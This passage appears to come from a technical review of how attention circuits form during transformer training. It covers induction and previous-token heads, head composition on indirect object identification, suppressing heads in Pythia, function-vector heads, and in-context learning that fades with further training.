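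Initializing at zero and merging matrices mainly affect the timing. In the toy loss, each added factor lengthens the plateau, and splitting a merged matrix into a query matrix and a key matrix adds a factor. Nichani and colleagues show that a disentangled transformer can compute everything an ordinary attention-only transformer can. But this result is about what the models can represent, and training can reach the same function by a different path when the weights are arranged differently.

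The restriction on the loss matters most for language models. In these models, a record of the previous token also helps predict common phrases, which gives the first layer a gradient that doesn't pass through the induction head. The restricted loss leaves out this gradient.

### Predicted and observed order

In the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, previous-token scores rise before prefix-matching scores. This seems to be the reverse of the order in the theory, where matching comes before previous-token attention.

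Much of the conflict disappears once one separates weights from attention patterns. The proof by Muşat and colleagues dates weights, whereas the previous-token and prefix-matching scores measure attention after the softmax. Since the slope of $\alpha$ is $\beta(1-p)$ times that of $\beta$, their equations fix a relation between the two numbers throughout training:

$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}=\alpha+\frac{e^{\alpha}-1}{2N-2}$$

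For any value of one number, this gives the other and both attention shares. The table does so for 16 pairs.

| Moment in training | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Last label's attention to its item | Query's attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| $\beta$ reaches ½ | 0.12 | 0.50 | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| $\alpha$ reaches ½ | 0.50 | 1.02 | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| First layer's attention reaches one half | 3.40 | 2.96 | 50% | 12% |
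| Second layer's attention reaches one half | 4.84 | 4.25 | 81% | 50% |

The attention patterns are still nearly uniform when both numbers have emerged by the proof's definition. In the equations, the first layer's attention then becomes sharp before the second layer's does, for two or more pairs. The second layer can't attend strongly to the right label until the first layer has retrieved the right item, because the second layer's attention score is $\beta p$. A researcher who tracked this model by its attention scores would conclude that it learns from the bottom up, although its matching weight began to grow first.

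The order in which the weights emerge also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 3 instead of ½, $\alpha$ would emerge before $\beta$. The recall measure of Bietti and colleagues is even more sensitive to early changes than a low threshold, since it depends only on which partner a matrix ranks first, not on the margin. A matrix can have perfect recall while the head's attention is almost uniform.

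In the language model, K-composition scores rise before sharp attention patterns appear. This fits a theory in which weights change first, but the scores can't establish which of the two heads changes first.

The size of the gap is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the equations, $\beta$ grows about thirty times faster when the first layer's attention reaches ½ than when $\alpha$ passes ½, so the two attention patterns sharpen almost together, as they did in Reddy's small network. In the language model, the two rises are about 2,000 steps and 200 million tokens apart. The most likely explanation is the extra gradient from common phrases, which the theory's choice of loss excludes.

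Previous-token heads may form early because they help with phrases. To test this, the same language model could be trained with a loss that counts only tokens completing a repeated pair, much as Bietti and colleagues counted only output characters. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink.

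## Other composed circuits, and what happens after they form

The gradient theory describes how one circuit develops until it works. On other tasks, transformers connect heads in other ways, and training can change a connection after it has formed. Measurements taken during training can show when these changes happen, but researchers have to intervene on the model to show that one head depends on another.

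### Two heads that can do without each other

A common test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs once, rather than "John", which occurs twice. GPT-2 small solves the task with several groups of heads in successive layers.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the indirect object identification task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a second marker, after which the model must give the other name. With six names there are only 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the accuracies don't show whether the models could handle new names.

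A model with one layer and one head gave about half the probability to each name in the sequence. With two heads in the same layer, it solved the task perfectly. One head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' embeddings, and the other's along the correct name's embedding minus the incorrect one's, so adding the outputs cancels the incorrect name.

Two heads can do this in a simple way without composition. If the names are $a$, $b$ and then $c$, the answer is $a+b-c$. One head can attend to the first two names and add them, while the other attends to the third and subtracts it. Neither needs the other's output, but both need positional information, and accuracy fell to about 70% when Adhikari trained the model without positional embeddings.

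Adhikari also describes the second head as attending to the opening name that isn't repeated. A single layer can't single out that name for a given pair of names, for the same reason it can't do induction, so the pattern in the attention maps must come from averaging over many pairs.

A model with two layers and one head in each could have used the same method, but it learned to compose. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from what the second head's queries, keys or values read, one path at a time. Accuracy dropped by about 100% without Q-composition, 93% without V-composition and 27% without K-composition. The paper's abstract attributes the composition to "query-key interactions", but in this test queries and values mattered more than keys. Accuracy without Q-composition was near zero, which is worse than guessing between the two names, so cutting the query path misdirects the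 model as well as depriving it of information.

The second head depends on the first head's output at the third name. The first head's attention there varies with which opening name is repeated. The second head, at the end of the sequence, then attends mainly to the third name and reads that output.

Adhikari suggests that training finds a composing circuit more easily than two heads that use separate parts of the residual stream. The evidence is a single comparison, in which the heads in the two-layer model were also twice as large. The study covers only fully trained models, so it shows that one head depends on another but not how the dependence formed.

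### A task that the model must infer

*Beyond Induction Heads*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, studies a different task, with detailed curves over training but less evidence of dependence. They gave a small model four item-label pairs followed by a query item. Each sequence belonged to one of three tasks, which assigned labels to items differently. They did not deliberately put the query's item among the examples, so the model had to infer the task from the example pairs.

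The model had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention patterns changed at each one. The last column of the table lists what those patterns imply about composition.

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | What the second head needs from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | Nothing |
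| 2 | about 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | Possibly the labels collected at the query |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels | The item that goes with each label |

In the first phase, the model ignores the examples and guesses among the labels that the three tasks give to the query's item. In the second phase, it has the example labels at the query's position. The classifier may use them without the second head, because it can read them directly from the residual stream.

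In the third phase, the second head's dependence on the first almost follows from the task. The second head attends to labels, but a label reliably identifies the task only together with its item, so the first head must already have copied the item's information to the label's position. This is the same job a previous-token head does. An induction head would use that information in its keys to pick one label. Here the second head collects information from the labels in general, so it probably needs the item information mainly in its values, which would be V-composition. Minegishi and colleagues did not test this by ablating the paths separately.

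They did test the second phase by intervention. They trained a simplified model with two tasks and masked its attention so that only the second-phase patterns could develop. There were as many labels as classes of items, and no class occurred twice in a sequence. The query then has two candidate labels, one from each task. If the wrong one appears among the examples, it must belong to another item, so the model can rule it out. With $K$ classes and four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, which gives an accuracy of

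$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{4}{K-1}\right).$$

That is 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. The trained models came very close to these values, so the attention pattern of the second phase is enough to explain its accuracy.

The composed circuit can form without the simpler circuits from the earlier phases. With 128 or more classes, where the formula predicts almost no gain from the second phase, the model went straight from the first phase to the third. With 32 classes, it skipped the first phase. When items of the same class varied a great deal, it skipped both the first and second phases.

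With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly and the heads specialised. One kept a pattern like that of the first phase, while the other passed through the second phase's pattern at around step 30,000 and ended with the third's. Circuits can therefore change abruptly even when accuracy rises smoothly.

The researchers also looked for these patterns in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on prompts with two labelled film reviews. Labels attended to their reviews mostly in early layers, and the query attended to labels mostly in later ones. One would expect this order if the same circuit were present, but averages over whole layers of a trained model can't show that any head uses another's output.

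### A suppressing head in Pythia

In larger models, public checkpoints let researchers follow a particular head through training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked indirect object identification in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, these models become worse than chance at choosing between the two names. The 160M model is least accurate at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, when it gives the correct name the higher logit in only 32% of prompts, even though its loss on ordinary text is still falling. Later in training, accuracy approaches 100%.

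Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two processes that develop at different times. Early on, a group of heads raises the probability of the repeated name. To test whether these heads copy the name, they replaced only the values that the heads read at its first mention with values from a prompt containing another name. The heads then raised the probability of the other name instead, so they do copy the name they read. The process that suppresses the repeated name develops later.

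They looked for the single head whose removal at the end of training most weakened the preference for the correct name, then measured that head at earlier checkpoints. The table gives its attention from the last token to the second mention of the repeated name, and the direct effect of its output on that name's logit.

| Step | Attention, 160M | Effect on logit, 160M | Attention, 410M | Effect on logit, 410M |
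|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 | 0.722 | −0.246 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 | – | – |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 | 0.336 | −2.105 |

In the 160M model, almost the whole rise in attention falls between two neighbouring checkpoints about 2 billion tokens apart. In the 410M model, attention later drops to less than half of what it was at step 3,000, while the effect on the logit grows more than eightfold. Someone who tracked only the attention would conclude that the head was losing importance. The researchers measured the 1B model only at the low point and at the end of training, where attention was 0.014 and 0.527 respectively.

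These curves show timing, and two other experiments give more evidence about what the head depends on. In the first, Dahiya and Blondin copied the trained head's query, key, value and output weights into the model at its low point and left everything else unchanged. In the 160M model, the average logit of the correct name went from 0.75 below that of the repeated name to 0.85 above it, which closed 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. The same operation closed 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Copying eight other heads chosen at random never closed more than 11%. Multiplying the immature head's output by up to 16 left the model below chance, so the immature head wasn't just a weaker version of the trained one.

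The transplant works only if the residual stream contains information the head can read. Much of the information it uses must therefore have been there after 1,000 or 2,000 steps, in roughly the directions the head would later read from. The later head seems to have been the missing part of this circuit. The transplant does not show that an earlier head supplied the information, since some of it could come from the tokens' own embeddings.

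The second experiment directly tested whether the suppressing head depends on the first feed-forward block, but only in the fully trained models. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the block's output with its output on a prompt where no name occurs twice. The head's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68 in the 160M model, from 0.34 to 0.16 in the 410M model and from 0.53 to 0.28 in the 1B model. When they changed only the direct connection from the block to the head, the attention did not change. The influence must therefore pass through components between the two, which they did not identify.

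In Pythia, the attention heads and the feed-forward part of a block read the same input, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the token at its own position and can't detect that a name has occurred before. An attention head has to compare the two mentions, and the suppressing head probably composes with one that does, such as a duplicate-token head. But nobody has followed such a pair through training in Pythia.

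The study also does not show that suppression depends on copying. Dahiya and Blondin point out that suppression may become useful only once the model can promote the repeated name, or that the training data may set the order in which the two develop. Deciding between these explanations would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

### The same roles in different heads

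The same order appears in two GPT-2 models that another group trained independently. At step 1,500, both models did badly on the task, and replacing the head that would later do the suppressing changed almost nothing. By the end of training, that head mattered in both models. The two models used different heads in the same layer.

This fits a broader result in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). As Dahiya and Blondin summarise it, the general algorithm and the roles within it can stay stable across training and model size even when different heads come to fill those roles. The K-composition curves in earlier studies track specific pairs of heads, so if a curve falls late in training, the model may have lost the circuit, or another pair of heads may now perform the same function.

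### Induction heads that become something else

The same head can also change its role during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers can extract it from the outputs of certain heads and add it to a model's computation, which makes the model perform the task without useful examples.

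To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example labels and measured how much it helped the model answer correctly. They call the result the function-vector score.

They followed both kinds of head through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or 2 billion tokens, which agrees with earlier estimates for Pythia. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. This is well after the window in which Olsson and colleagues had suggested other composing heads might form alongside induction heads, though function-vector heads may not compose at all.

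Many of the strongest function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training. These scores rose at the same time as those of lasting induction heads, then declined as the function-vector scores grew. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because function-vector scores were low in every head until long after induction heads had formed, so heads had little opportunity to change that way.

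Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone that makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Alternatively, some heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses. They favour the first because function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal by themselves, but they concede that it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads. If a head can acquire the later role directly, induction is not a necessary stage for every head, though the model as a whole may still need it. Removing induction heads during training could show whether function-vector heads still form without them, but they leave that experiment to future work.

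In their ablations, when the prompt contained ten examples of a task, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads that had low function-vector scores did about as little harm as removing random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, however, the in-context learning score depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Induction heads therefore still have a function after function-vector heads appear, but that function is something other than learning a task from examples.

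None of these measurements includes the previous-token head, the earlier half of the circuit. When an induction head turns into a function-vector head, it may stop reading from the previous-token head, or it may keep reading the same output and use it differently. Composition scores for these heads at successive Pythia checkpoints would help show which happens.

### In-context learning that fades

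In small models, an ability can disappear with further training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained models on an image-labelling task for much longer than earlier work had. The models first learned to use the labels in the context, then slowly came to rely on labels stored in their weights, while the training loss kept falling. They made this shift even though using the context was enough to solve the task.

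Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied what happens to the heads after they form. They used almost the same two-layer model as in the clamping experiments and the same kind of sequence, such as A 0 B 1 A, but each of the 12,800 image classes kept the same label throughout training. One of the two context images always belonged to the same class as the final image. The model could therefore either copy the label from the context or memorise it.

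The network ends up with a mixture of the two. It memorises which label belongs to A, looks for that label in the context and copies it, whichever image it follows. If the label isn't in the context, the network does little better than chance. The researchers distinguished this mixed strategy from induction by swapping the two labels, as in A 1 B 0 A. Induction gives 1, the label that now follows A, while the mixed strategy gives the memorised 0. Both strategies were present between about 3 and 20 million training sequences, with induction stronger at first and the mixed strategy stronger later.

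### What remains of the circuit

Composition between the layers outlasts induction. At the end of training, Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's output from the second layer's queries, keys and values, one at a time. They tested the model on sequences where only the mixed strategy works and guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy.

| First layer's output removed from | Accuracy |
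|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Second-layer queries | 95.4% |
| Second-layer values | 59.3% |
| Second-layer keys | 57.5% |

The second layer still depends on the first through K- and V-composition, although the mixed strategy doesn't require composition and a one-layer model can learn it too.

The change is in the first layer, whose heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the key at the label 0 used to contain A because A came before it. Now the first layer seems to turn the label 0 into something resembling a typical image of its class, so the final A still matches. Singh and colleagues believe this is the mechanism but could not verify it directly.

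They confirmed that the change is in the first layer by swapping weights between checkpoints of the same run. When they replaced every checkpoint's second layer with the fully trained one, behaviour hardly changed at any point after the initial plateau, including the period when induction dominated. When they fixed the embeddings and first layer at one checkpoint and let the other weights change as they had in the original run, behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint. The induction heads therefore still work in much the same way, but they no longer perform induction.

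The previous-token score would show this change immediately, but a composition score might not show it at all, because it doesn't measure where the earlier head attends.

### How the two strategies help and hinder each other

The shared second layer also affects how induction starts. Singh and colleagues trained a new model on data where labels changed from sequence to sequence, so only induction could solve the task. The loss stayed on a long plateau because there were so many classes. The model learned induction quickly when they gave it the second layer and output matrix from the end of the earlier run. Second-layer heads that had come to implement the mixed strategy could implement induction again once the first layer adapted to them.

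Those weights might have been suitable only because the model had used induction earlier in the same run. To rule this out, the researchers trained another model on data where only the mixed strategy works and reused its second-layer weights from various checkpoints. Weights from about 10 to 32 million sequences into training allowed induction to form, while earlier and later ones did not. A head in a later layer can therefore develop for one purpose before a head in an earlier layer connects to it for another. This help is temporary, since switching to the ordinary training data no longer produced induction once the mixed strategy had fully formed.

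A small mathematical model reproduces this course. It extends the toy loss from the clamping experiments to two mechanisms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The starred vectors are the targets, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, which both strategies use. In the first layer, each token attends either to the previous token, represented by $a$, or to itself, represented by $d$. Since $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ only 20, $a$ learns faster, and induction appears first. Even perfect induction leaves a small factor $\mu$ in the first bracket, so the loss can still fall as $d$ improves. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, and eventually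 $a$ returns to zero.

The researchers chose the terms of this model to match what they had seen, so the match is weak evidence. But the model also predicts that if $\mu$ is zero, induction should last, because it is as good as its rival. In the original data, the context image and the final image were usually different pictures of the same character, which may have made matching them harder than matching an image to a memorised label. When Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, induction persisted to the end of training. In 12-layer transformers with MLPs, where fading is much slower, the same change removed any sign of a decline.

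Repeated tokens in text are identical, as they are in the modified data. This may be one reason the in-context learning score stayed level after the phase change in the language models that Olsson and colleagues trained, although their runs may also have been too short to show any fading.
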